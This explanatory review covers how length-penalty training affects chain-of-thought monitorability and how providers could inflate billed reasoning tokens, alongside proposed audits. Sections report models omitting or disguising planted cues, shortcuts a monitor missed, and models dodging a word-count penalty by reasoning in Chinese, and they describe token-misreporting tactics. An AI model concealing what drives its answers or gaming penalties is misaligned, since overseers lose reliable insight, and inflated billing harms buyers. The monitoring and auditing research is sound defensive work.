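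Habits learned under a length penalty on maths can also carry over to other tasks. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a LessWrong post about experiments by Luc Feron and a co-author, describes a version of Qwen3-4B trained with Arora and Zanette's reward. The researchers asked the original and trained models to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens. The original model recited the text word by word and found the single mistake in 94% of runs. The trained model found it in 84%, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs at a time. The drop is only suggestive, since each model had 100 runs. Asking the trained model to work step by step brought back the word-by-word method, so training had changed its habits more than its abilities.

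### Can a reader still see what drove the answer?

Developers also use the chain of thought for oversight. If a model changes its answer to please a user, its reasoning may show this even when the answer doesn't. A model trained to reason briefly might leave out that evidence.

In the usual test, researchers add a hint to a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which they first record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

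This test has several weaknesses. A model that gives varying answers will sometimes change its answer by chance. It may mention the professor and then claim to ignore the advice. The paper also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so omitting it is not clear evidence of unfaithfulness. And the test covers only influences planted by researchers, which may be easier to spot than the ones that matter when people use the model.

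*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that corrects for chance. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 30% without it. The hint then accounts for at least half of the hinted answers, so a monitor that sees only the chain of thought should flag at least half of them. If it flags 40% of them, its detection score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The researchers multiply this score by a term that falls when the monitor raises false alarms, to get a result between 0 and 1.

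The study trained two Qwen3 models and Olmo3-7B-Think on competition maths, using ThinkPrune's hard limit, the Kimi reward and L1's requested lengths. It tested each L1-trained model with requests for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gave five settings for each original model and 15 combinations in all.

When the planted cue was a user's political or personal preference, the monitor did almost as well as before. No score fell by more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The short outputs still began with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it, which takes only a sentence.

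Results were less reassuring on medical questions, where the cue was a sentence such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with L1's 512-token request they fell by more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, the score dropped from 0.87 to 0.62. The same L1 model lost little when the request was for 3,000 tokens, so the difference came from the shorter reasoning, not from separate training.

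The number of tokens mattered less than how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's. Olmo3 with the 512-token request wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet scored 0.49 against 0.83. The models also differed in how their shortened reasoning concealed the cue. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning it, and the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the hinted answers, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often cited the colleagues as confirming a conclusion it claimed to have reached on medical grounds. Some trained models were more easily swayed. For Qwen3-4B with the 512-token request, the effect of the colleagues' supposed opinion on its answers rose from 21 to 31 percentage points.

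### A clear explanation for inconsistent answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also asked whether the chain of thought helps someone predict what the model will do next. Other language models saw its answer to one case, such as a patient's risk of diabetes, and predicted its answer to a similar case. The score is

gain = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

where a_cot and a_no are the accuracy of the predictions with and without the chain of thought. For the original Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is about 30% of the possible improvement.

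This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, mainly because the trained models gave less consistent answers when asked the same question again, not because text was missing. No explanation can make inconsistent answers predictable. The original Olmo3 diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from the patient's glucose level. After L1 training, when prompted for 1,000 tokens, it still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably. The Kimi reward, by contrast, shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and slightly improved the score.

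The researchers compared the trained models with the originals, not with models given the same maths training without length pressure, so some of the inconsistency could come from the maths training.

### Contrary results

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* tested models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions with hints and found that they became more open about relying on the hint as their reasoning got shorter, the opposite of what critics of length penalties expect. This held for Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model and an R1-distilled model. The trained models were also more open than the originals at the same length, so shorter answers don't fully explain the change.

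Arora and Zanette found a decline by searching the text for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Feron and a co-author instead asked a language model whether the reasoning said that the answer depended on the hint. By this standard, Arora and Zanette's own models showed an increase. Moving the hint from the start of the prompt to the middle or end also changed the results considerably.

The amount of compression probably can't explain the disagreement with the medical results, because the strongest penalty cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length. The reward may matter more, since Feron and the co-author penalized length only in correct answers, whereas L1 holds every answer to a requested length. Feron and the co-author's test also doesn't count false alarms or correct for answers that would have changed anyway, so the medical results deserve more weight as a measure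 of what a monitor can detect. In an earlier experiment cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitoring, but models learned to evade it by reasoning in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words.

All these tests look for a planted influence, but a penalty can also create shortcuts. Feron and a co-author asked their most compressed version of Qwen3-4B to move one method out of a block of code and return the whole block. On two tasks, it often stopped writing near where the method had been, leaving out later methods that needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need editing, the model completed the task as well as before. A language model that searched the chains of thought for the omission could not detect it.

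## Does a per-token price reward a provider for longer reasoning?

A provider that charges per token can bill for fewer tokens when its model reasons more briefly. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol writes 8,200 output tokens for a request at $20 per million, and generating them costs the provider $16 per million (an invented figure). The provider makes a profit of $0.0328. If 2,000 of those tokens were padding, removing them would cut its profit by $0.008, or about a quarter.

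But the buyer can switch to a competitor, so longer reasoning raises profit only if the buyer stays. The amount of unnecessary reasoning a provider can bill for therefore depends on how much competition it faces.

### A market in which providers choose the compute

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, analyse such a market as a game between providers. Each one sells answers from its own model and decides how much test-time compute to spend on a given kind of task. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer, whether it goes into one long chain of thought or into several attempts. At each compute level, provider i's answers have an average quality q_i (in dollars), a price p_i and a generation cost c_i. From these come three quantities:

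- The buyer's value is V_i = q_i − p_i.
- The provider's utility is U_i = s_i · (p_i − c_i), where s_i is its share of the market.
- Each request adds q_i − c_i to total welfare, the combined gain of buyers and providers. The price cancels out because it only moves money from one to the other.

The researchers assume in their game that more compute never lowers average quality and always increases the provider's margin, p_i − c_i. They justify the second assumption by saying that a provider is unlikely to charge less for a unit of compute than it costs. A provider that charges more for each token than it costs to generate makes more profit when it generates more tokens.

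Suppose that buyers always choose the offer with the highest value. The leading provider is the one that could offer the most value. In equilibrium, when no provider can gain by changing only its own compute, the leader serves every request. It uses as much compute as it can while still beating the best offer any rival could make. Using less would reduce its profit, and using more would lose the market to that rival. The larger the leader's advantage over its closest rival, the more compute it can waste.

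The researchers also prove that providers who take turns making profitable changes will reach an equilibrium in a finite number of steps. A market could therefore reach this outcome gradually, without anyone planning it.

### Two providers and one buyer

In the paper's example, two providers can each run in a low-compute or a high-compute mode, and both charge 25% more than their costs. The buyer values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. These are the figures for provider 1:

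| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Worth of that accuracy to the buyer | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Generation cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.3125 | $1.25 |
| Buyer's value | $1.0875 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit | $0.0625 | $0.25 |
| Total welfare | $1.15 | $0.80 |

Provider 2 is right 50% of the time at a cost of $0.50 in its low mode, and 95% of the time at a cost of $10 in its high mode. The low mode is worth $0.375 to the buyer, and the high mode would leave the buyer $10.60 worse off. The buyer therefore prefers provider 1 in either mode.

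Provider 1 keeps the customer and raises its profit from $0.0625 to $0.25 by moving from low to high compute. The extra compute adds 20 points of accuracy, worth $0.40 to the buyer, but costs $0.75 to generate. Total welfare therefore falls by $0.35, from $1.15 to $0.80. The buyer loses $0.5375, of which the provider gains only $0.1875.

The extra tokens in this example make the answers more accurate, so they are not padding, but they cost more than the improvement is worth. A test that detects only tokens with no effect on accuracy would miss this kind of excess.

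If provider 2's low mode cost less than $0.36 to run, provider 2 could offer the buyer more than the $0.55 available from provider 1's high mode. Provider 1 would then have to return to low compute.

The result also depends on the fixed markup. Provider 1 could stay at low compute and raise its price from $0.3125 to just under $1.025, and the buyer would still do slightly better than with provider 2. Provider 1's profit would be almost $0.775, about three times what it earns from high compute. A provider that can freely set the price of each job has no reason to waste compute, because it earns more by running the most efficient service and charging more for it.

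In practice, though, a provider usually sets one price per token for a model, whatever the task. The provider may be far ahead of its rivals on one kind of task and barely ahead on another, and it can vary the amount of reasoning by task more easily than the price. Buyers may also notice a higher listed price sooner than a higher token count. Under these conditions, a provider can charge more by lengthening the reasoning when raising the price per token would drive buyers away. The paper does not test how often these conditions hold.

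### How much waste the simulations found

Artola Velasco and colleagues then ran the game with measurements from real models. Nine simulated providers each served a small Llama or Qwen model that was not trained for long reasoning, and the models answered questions from GSM8K, a grade-school maths test. Providers used more compute by sampling more answers to each question, from 1 to 64, and a separate scoring model picked the best. The buyer paid for every sampled answer. The researchers took token prices from public listings, ranging from $0.065 to $0.20 per million tokens, and again assumed that providers charged 25% more than their costs.

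The paper gives the value of accuracy on this test as $0.008 per percentage point, but its results fit only if $0.008 is the value of a correct answer. In one setting, the buyer pays $0.00033 per question and keeps $0.0071 of value after paying. These add up to about 93% of $0.008, and 93% is a plausible accuracy for the leading model. The simulated buyers therefore value 1,000 correct answers at $8.

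Buyers in the simulation do not always choose the best offer, and a parameter, β, sets how closely their choices follow value. At the main setting of β = 1,000, an offer worth $1 more per 1,000 questions attracts 2.7 times as many buyers. The researchers based this setting on laboratory studies of how people play simple games.

The price of anarchy was 1.19. This is the highest total welfare that providers could achieve by choosing their compute levels together, divided by the welfare in equilibrium, so the market lost about 16% of the achievable welfare. The leading provider sampled 16 answers per question. If it had served every buyer, total welfare per 1,000 questions would have been $6.43 with 16 answers and $7.36 with two.

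Most of the waste disappeared when buyers were better at comparing offers. The table gives prices and welfare per 1,000 questions:

| β | Answers sampled per question | Price | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32 | $1.60 | $4.70 |
| 1,000 | 16 | $1.20 | $5.80 |
| 100,000 | 4 | $0.33 | $7.20 |

The value of a correct answer also matters. When a correct answer was worth $0.008, total welfare with β at 1,000 was about 20% below the best possible. The gap was 38% at $0.004 and 10% at $0.016. These gaps include the loss from buyers choosing worse providers as well as the loss from excess compute. But they suggest that the problem is smaller, as a share of total welfare, when a correct answer is worth a lot compared with the tokens.

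The inefficiency was much smaller, about 0.6%, in the simulation of reasoning models, where three providers served models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The headline figure of 19% is therefore about sampling many answers, not an estimate of how much a per-token price lengthens a chain of thought.

The simulation with reasoning models could hardly have shown a large loss from extra tokens. These models have no effort setting, so the researchers generated 32 outputs for each question, sorted them by length and treated each fifth as a level of effort. They discarded outputs with almost no reasoning and those over 2,048 tokens. At $0.175 per million tokens, the highest of the three prices, 2,048 tokens cost less than $0.0004, which is under 5% of the value assigned to a correct answer.

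The discarded outputs made up 41.5% of the total on GSM8K, 89% on the science test GPQA and 97% on AIME. The remaining AIME outputs were very unrepresentative. Judging by the reported values, the shortest fifth of the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs was always correct, but the same model scored 55.4% on AIME 2024 in the DLER tests. Sorting outputs by length also doesn't show what would happen if a provider made the model reason for longer, since some outputs are long only because the attempt went wrong.

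More money is at stake with expensive models. The 8,000 reasoning tokens in the GPT-5.6 Sol example cost $0.16, about 450 times the maximum cost of a reasoning output in the simulation. The paper doesn't include a model at such prices, so it doesn't show how strong the incentive is where reasoning is longest and most expensive.

### Paying for quality through an auction

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose replacing the per-token price with a second-price auction. The buyer gives a platform a small set of representative questions. Each provider chooses a compute level, measures its quality on those questions, and bids that quality together with a price. The platform gives the job to the provider whose bid has the highest quality minus price. The buyer then pays

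payment = winner's quality − value offered by the runner-up

The winning provider's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so it gains nothing by bidding above its cost. An improvement worth ten cents to the buyer raises the payment by ten cents. More compute is therefore profitable only if it costs less than the improvement is worth, so the most profitable compute level for the winner also maximizes total welfare.

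In the two-provider example, provider 2 would bid its low mode at cost, offering the buyer a value of $1.00 − $0.50 = $0.50. Provider 1 would win with its low mode. The buyer is guaranteed only as much value as the runner-up offers, and the winner keeps the rest, so provider 1 would receive $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90 and make a profit of $0.65 after costs of $0.25. With high compute, it would receive $1.30 but make a profit of only $0.30. Total welfare returns to $1.15, but the buyer gets only $0.50 of it, slightly less than the $0.55 from provider 1's wasteful mode.

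In the GSM8K simulations, buyers did better under the auction. The amounts are again per 1,000 questions, with β at 1,000 for the market:

| | Market, many answers | Auction, many answers | Market, reasoning models | Auction, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' value | $5.50 | $7.10 | $7.10 | $7.30 |
| Price | $1.20 | $0.32 | $0.18 | $0.30 |
| Providers' profit | $0.25 | $0.18 | $0.04 | $0.12 |
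| Total welfare | $5.80 | $7.30 | $7.10 | $7.40 |

For the models that sampled many answers, the auction cut the number of answers from 16 to two. For the reasoning models, the market and the auction led to the same level of effort, the fourth of five. The auction's gain with reasoning models came from sending every buyer to the best provider, so it is not evidence that the auction would shorten reasoning.

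Buyers did worse in some other simulations. For reasoning models on AIME, the price per 1,000 questions rose from $0.33 in the market to $4.16 in the auction, and buyers' value fell. The winner had little competition at the low effort it chose, so it could keep most of the gain. The exact amounts mean little because they are based on the 3% of outputs that the researchers kept, but the same problem occurs in the example above, which doesn't use doubtful data.

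The auction also requires someone to measure quality and put a dollar value on it. Otherwise a provider could win by promising accuracy that it doesn't deliver. In an extended version, the platform checks a sample of the winner's answers and bases the payment on the result. The researchers prove that a provider then can't gain by exaggerating. Such checks are feasible for maths problems with known answers or code with tests. For open-ended requests, the platform might have to use a language model as the judge, and if that model gave longer responses higher scores, providers would again earn more for length.

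The researchers have not tried the auction in a real market, and they acknowledge that providers could collude on their bids. Providers whose profits would fall also have little reason to join, but the researchers suggest that a platform offering better value might attract enough buyers to make joining worthwhile.

### Charging for extra sampled answers

In the game, the buyer can judge an offer by its average quality and price. In *Strategic Self-Consistency*, Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) consider a provider that misleads the buyer about how much work a question needed. The provider samples several answers and returns the most common one, a method called self-consistency. To avoid unnecessary sampling, it commits to a public rule for stopping once the leading answer is far enough ahead. It shows the buyer every answer it sampled.

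This openness does not fully protect the buyer. The researchers show that a dishonest provider could keep sampling after meeting the rule's condition for stopping and still present a record that appears to follow the rule. The token count on the bill is accurate, since the provider does generate the additional answers. But those answers are close to pure padding, because the question was already settled under the rule.

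The amount of extra sampling varied widely between questions. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1:

| Test | Median extra answers | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 3 | 3.1 |
| GPQA | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| AIME | 3 | 39.9 | 69.6 |

Two models without long reasoning followed a similar pattern, with medians between zero and five. On a typical question, the provider could add little or nothing. On AIME, at least 85% of the reasoning model's extra answers came from a tenth of the questions, or about three problems. The provider can add more on hard questions because the model's answers are divided, so even an honest provider would need many samples before one answer was clearly the most common.

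The long tail may partly come from the method. For the reasoning model, the researchers generated 32 answers to each question and then drew repeatedly from that stored set, up to 5,000 extra answers. If two answers were equally common in the set, neither would tend to gain a lead, and sampling could go on for a very long time. Exact ties are less likely among the model's true answer probabilities.

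Checking each record more strictly made little difference to how much the provider could add. Qiu and colleagues expect that an auditor who combined evidence from many requests would be more likely to notice repeated overcharging. Their results cover the number of attempts, and they did not test whether a provider could lengthen a single chain of thought in the same way.

### When more tokens do not bring more profit

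Both studies assume that each additional token earns the provider money. The game's profit formula suggests several conditions under which it would not, but neither paper tests them.

One is scarce capacity. At the invented cost of $16 per million tokens and the price of $20, a provider that can generate a billion tokens an hour makes at most $4,000 an hour. If it has spare capacity, doubling the length of a request doubles the profit on it. If it already has more requests than it can serve, it makes $4,000 an hour however long each request is. Doubling the length from 4,100 to 8,200 tokens then earns nothing extra and cuts the number of requests it can serve each hour from about 244,000 to about 122,000. If buyers valued the shorter answers almost as much, the provider could charge more per token for them.

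The cost of generating a token can also rise with the length of the output, because the model has to store and process more earlier text for each new token. If the price per token is flat, the provider's margin per token then shrinks as the output grows and could eventually become negative. Under a fixed subscription fee, every extra token adds to the provider's costs without adding revenue.

Competition from other companies that run the same open model also limits this incentive. In the two-provider example, suppose a third company runs provider 1's model and charges 5% more for it. The buyer would get a value of about $1.07 from the third company's low mode but only $0.55 from provider 1's high mode, so provider 1 would have to return to its low mode, worth about $1.09 to the buyer, to keep the customer. A developer whose model nobody else can run doesn't face this competition.

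This protection depends on buyers comparing cost per task. Buyers who compare only the listed prices per token may miss that one company's settings produce longer outputs. Much of a model's output length also comes from its training, which is the same whichever company runs the model, so switching companies may lower the price per token without shortening the reasoning.

Competition has probably reduced the margin on each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a preprint on token prices, estimates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than their cost. The price gap alone doesn't establish this, because R1 could have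 been cheaper to run than o1, or DeepSeek could have sold it below cost. The preprint also has no data on how long the models reasoned.

Thinner margins would not necessarily make outputs shorter. Artola Velasco and colleagues repeated their GSM8K simulations with markups of 15% and 5%, and the models that sampled many answers still used the same amount of compute. If the margin on every token shrinks by the same proportion, the most profitable level of compute stays the same. But the profit per 1,000 questions fell from $0.25 to $0.06, and a real provider might not risk its reputation for that amount.

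### Incentive and conduct

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated providers' decisions using open models and public prices, as did Qiu and colleagues. Such simulations are a reasonable way to test whether a strategy would be profitable, but neither group observed a company lengthening its outputs for revenue. Long outputs from a commercial model wouldn't show that the company was doing this, since they can have other causes.

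GPT-6 Astra's higher price and advertised token savings fit the other strategy in the two-provider example, charging more for efficient reasoning. This is only weak evidence against deliberate lengthening, because a model can use fewer tokens than another and still use more than its buyers would choose.

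## Can a buyer tell whether the tokens on the bill were real and needed?

A buyer who thinks a bill is too high may have any of three complaints. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol's bill for a request lists 8,000 reasoning tokens at $20 per million:

- **Invented tokens.** The model wrote 6,000 reasoning tokens, and the provider reported 8,000.
- **Recounted tokens.** The model wrote 6,000 tokens, and the provider divided the same text into 8,000 smaller ones.
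- **Unneeded tokens.** The model did write 8,000 tokens, but 2,000 of them did nothing for the answer.

Each costs the buyer $0.04. Invented and recounted tokens change the bill but not the output, so only unneeded tokens are strictly output-length gaming.

Buyers can count the visible tokens themselves if the provider publishes its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The online article *measuring tokens* recommends such local counts but warns that adding the prompt and answer tokens gives the wrong total, partly because providers hide the reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token in four OpenAI models of the time, so a buyer could have checked only 2% to 4% of the output.

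An unusually high token count is weak evidence by itself, because the same prompt can lead to reasoning of very different lengths. Simple neural networks trained to predict the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning came within 25% of the true length only 20% to 29% of the time.

### The same text, counted as more tokens

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. Most vocabularies include tokens as short as single characters, so the same text can be divided in many ways. The buyer sees the same word either way, and the provider's generation cost doesn't change.

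Competition could strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. Suppose one provider charges $20 per million tokens and counts honestly. A rival that runs the same model could advertise $16 and report 25% more tokens than the model generated. It would earn the same from each request but look 20% cheaper to anyone comparing listed prices.

One defence is to make the provider publish the model's probabilities at each step. Many providers use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With the published probabilities, a buyer could contest a bill that includes a token outside that set. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the longest division of the output into tokens that passes this test, so no known method is fast in every case.

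But a provider can profit from any longer division that passes. The researchers tried this with a small Llama model and 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, and found that a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% with p at 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. On a request that should cost $0.164, the overcharge would be up to about 1.8 cents at the highest p and 0.05 cents at the lowest. The model ran at a temperature of 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The method succeeded at temperatures above 1.0, which suit creative writing. The risk is probably smaller for maths and code, but the test can't be applied to a provider that publishes no probabilities.

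The researchers would rather remove the incentive. If two ways of dividing a text have different prices, a provider gains by reporting the more expensive one, so the price should depend only on the text. They prove that, if a bill adds up a price for each token, every token has to cost the sum of the prices of its characters. With the same price r_c for every character, this gives

price = r_c × number of characters

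If tokens average four characters, $20 per million tokens is equivalent to $5 per million characters. At the per-character price, the eight characters in "Damascus" would cost $0.00004 however the provider split the word into tokens. At the per-token price, the word costs $0.00004 as two tokens and $0.00008 as four.

The drawback for providers is that generating a token costs about the same however many characters it contains, so their profit margin would vary between outputs. A provider could keep its average margin by setting the price per character to its token price times the average number of tokens per character in past outputs. With this rule and an original margin of 20%, serving the small Llama model was still profitable for 92.4% of outputs. The loss-making outputs had few characters per token, as many non-English answers do. Providers might therefore want to charge more for some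 languages, and they would have a reason to develop tokenizers that fit more text into each token.

Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier. If a provider makes a profit on each additional character, as it did on each additional token in *Test-Time Compute Games*, longer output still increases its profit. And if the reasoning is hidden, a provider could misreport the number of characters as easily as the number of tokens.

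### CoIn: checking reasoning without reading it

Another approach is to let a trusted third party audit the hidden text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, describe a system in which the auditor checks fingerprints of the reasoning and never receives the full text. It works as follows:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 512 tokens. It runs each token and each block through an embedding model chosen by the auditor, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A token's numbers and its block's numbers together make up the token's fingerprint.
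2. The provider converts each fingerprint into a hash, a short code that changes if the fingerprint changes. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. It gives this final hash, called the root, to the auditor.
3. A buyer who doubts the bill selects tokens at random. The provider hands over their fingerprints and the hashes that connect them to the root.
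4. The auditor recalculates the root. If the result differs from the original, the provider's evidence doesn't match the record it committed to.

This structure is called a hash tree. For 8,000 reasoning tokens, its bottom level has 8,192 places (the next power of two), so checking one token requires only 13 connecting hashes.

A matching root shows that the fingerprints belong to the record, but not that the text contributed to the answer. CoIn therefore adds two small neural networks. One estimates whether the selected tokens fit their block, and the other whether the block is relevant to the answer. The auditor starts with 30% of the blocks and checks more if the scores are too low. If none of the checks succeeds, the auditor flags the response, and the buyer can ask the provider to disclose the reasoning.

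The researchers tested CoIn by adding filler to reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The detection rate was 94.7% when there was three times as much filler as original reasoning. That much filler would add 24,000 tokens to the 8,000-token example and raise the bill from $0.164 to $0.644. When only 10% of the tokens were forged, the detection rate was 40.1%. Sun and colleagues note that a provider gains less from small amounts of inflation, but 10% of a large customer's spending could still be a lot of money.

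Checking more requests would make detection more likely. If each audit independently had a 40.1% chance of detecting the forgery, ten audits would detect it at least once with a probability of 99.4%. But honest providers would fail some audits too, so the auditor would need to know how often that happens. In separate tests of the two networks, the one that compared blocks with answers misclassified about 12% of honest samples, and the one that compared tokens with blocks misclassified about 17%. A full audit gives the provider several chances to pass, so these figures are not its error rates.

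Some honest reasoning fails a relevance test because it includes dead ends that have little to do with the final answer. Those dead ends may still have been useful, since ruling out a wrong approach can help the model find the right one. Relevance is therefore a poor measure of whether the tokens were needed.

CoIn also requires the buyer to trust the auditor, and both to trust the provider to compute the fingerprints from the model's real reasoning. The provider has to cooperate with the audits and reveal some information about its reasoning. In a test on 100 maths samples, the researchers could reconstruct the general meaning of a block from the exposed data, though not its wording. Providers conceal reasoning partly to stop competitors from copying their models, so revealing even the general meaning might discourage them from taking part.

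### PALACE: estimating the hidden length

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes PALACE, a system that requires nothing from the provider during an audit. A small language model reads the buyer's prompt and the visible answer, then estimates how many reasoning tokens the provider's model used. The buyer compares the estimate with the bill.

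The researchers trained the estimator with GRPO, using the reward

R = max(0, 1 − |estimate − true length| / true length)

An estimate of 6,000 tokens for reasoning that really took 8,000 earns 0.75. PALACE also sorts prompts by subject and uses a separately trained add-on for each one. These are the results for an estimator with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true length | Error in total length |
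|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88.4% | 4.8% |
| Maths | 63.8% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 16.7% |

The high score on general questions is less impressive than it looks, because about three fifths of them took between 500 and 1,100 reasoning tokens. A simple network given only the lengths of the prompt and the answer came within 33% of the true count on 68% of the general questions, but on only 27% of the maths problems. PALACE's advantage is therefore much larger in maths. The choice of estimator also matters, since a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 34% on coding.

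A tolerance of 33% is too wide for checking a single bill. If the true length is 6,000 tokens, any estimate from about 4,000 to 8,000 counts as accurate, so such an estimate might not reveal the 2,000 invented tokens in the example. For more than a third of the maths problems, the estimate was off by more than 33% even though nobody had inflated the count.

PALACE is more useful for a large batch of requests, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Its error on the total for maths is about 7%, so a buyer could probably notice a monthly bill that was 30% too high, but could not distinguish a 7% overcharge from PALACE's error.

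The provider has to release a sample of prompts with their full reasoning and answers before the estimator can be trained. The buyer has to trust that the provider's models generated this sample and that it represents normal use. Wang and colleagues used data from DeepSeek-R1 and a model distilled from it, both of which show their reasoning, so the estimator's accuracy could differ for a commercial model that hides its reasoning.

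PALACE also learns how long a model's reasoning usually is, including any padding the model acquired in training. It might therefore detect a provider's false count, but it would not detect padding that the model always writes.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that token audits are unreliable when they depend on evidence that the provider controls.

### Tying the bill to the computation

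*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a billing protocol, TokenProv, that would give an auditor stronger evidence. It is for software agents, which may call a model many times through a broker that chooses the provider. The buyer then receives one total for calls they never saw, and the total could include the same call twice.

Under TokenProv, the buyer signs an authorization that limits spending and the number of calls. The agent software, the broker and the provider sign records as they pass each call along. An auditor then matches every call the provider accepted with exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill.

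A signature shows who reported a token count, but a provider can sign a false count. TokenProv therefore offers two ways to connect the count to the computation. The provider can run the model in a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that certifies which program ran, or it can commit to a record of the computation and produce a cryptographic proof later if an auditor asks.

The auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries in the researchers' tests. In tests with five models, the system processed requests at 94% to 107% of the normal rate and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of work to each. These speed figures are for the version with signed provider receipts, so they don't show the full overhead of proving the computation. Providers and brokers would also have to adopt the protocol. Even then, the proof would show only whether the model generated the tokens, so a buyer could still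 be billed accurately for thousands of tokens of padding.

### Asking for a longer answer

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test for real but unneeded tokens without the provider's help. The tester sends each question in two separate requests, one unchanged and one that also asks for a longer answer. If the service has already lengthened its answers, asking for a longer one should have less effect.

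The researchers observed this pattern in four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The first push towards longer answers greatly reduced the probability of the end-of-sequence token. A further push usually added fewer tokens because it could reduce that probability only a little more.

The test uses 20 multiple-choice questions. For each one, the researchers calculate the growth from the original length L_0 to the new length L_1:

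growth = (L_1 − L_0) / (L_0 + 1)

A question scores 2 if the answer doesn't grow, 1 if it grows by 60% or less, and 0 if it grows by more than 60%. An answer that goes from 200 tokens to 400 scores 0, while one that goes from 600 to 750 scores 1. The researchers add up the three highest scores and flag the service if the total is at least 3. They use only the highest scores because a provider might lengthen just some of its answers. A service can therefore be flagged even if 17 of the 20 questions score 0.

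On the open models, the detection rate averaged 85.1% across services that lengthened anywhere from none to all of their answers. The false-alarm rate averaged below 2% under each of three ordinary set-ups, but it was 7.3% in one case, when Qwen3-32B had a general instruction to be helpful. With 50 questions instead of 20, the detection rate rose to 94.4%.

The researchers then tested 15 third-party services that offered OpenAI models, and flagged seven of them. The results depend strongly on which model the service advertised:

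| Advertised model | Services tested | Services flagged | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| gpt-5.4 | 3 | 2 | 1, 3, 3 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 2 | 1 | 0, 3 |
| codex-auto-review | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues say these results don't prove deliberate manipulation, because they don't know how the services were set up. They kept the services anonymous for that reason. They also define manipulation broadly, to include any undisclosed change that increases billable output, even one the provider made to improve the answers.

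All seven flagged services advertised GPT-5-series models, while four of the eight unflagged ones advertised gpt-4o-mini. If the seven flags had fallen at random among the 15 services, all four gpt-4o-mini services would have gone unflagged only about one time in twenty. The newer models may simply respond differently to a request for length. The researchers chose the 60% threshold using other models, so the low false-alarm rate may not apply to these.

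Hidden reasoning could also produce this pattern. GPT-5-series models can reason before they answer, whereas gpt-4o-mini does not. If an answer grows from 100 tokens to 300, but the service's count also includes 400 reasoning tokens each time, the total grows by only 40%, from 500 to 700, and the question scores 1 instead of 0. The audit assumes that the buyer can see every output token on the bill, so it would not be valid for counts that include hidden reasoning.

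Differences between models can't explain all the differences in score, because two services that both advertised gpt-5.6-luna scored 0 and 3. But six of the seven flagged services scored exactly 3, the minimum for a flag, so a small change in a few answers could have removed their flags. Running the same questions several times on these services and on OpenAI's own would show how much of the difference comes from chance or from the models themselves.

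Even a reliable version of this test would cover only visible output, which is usually a small part of a reasoning model's bill. It would also miss padding learned in training if the model still wrote much more when asked.

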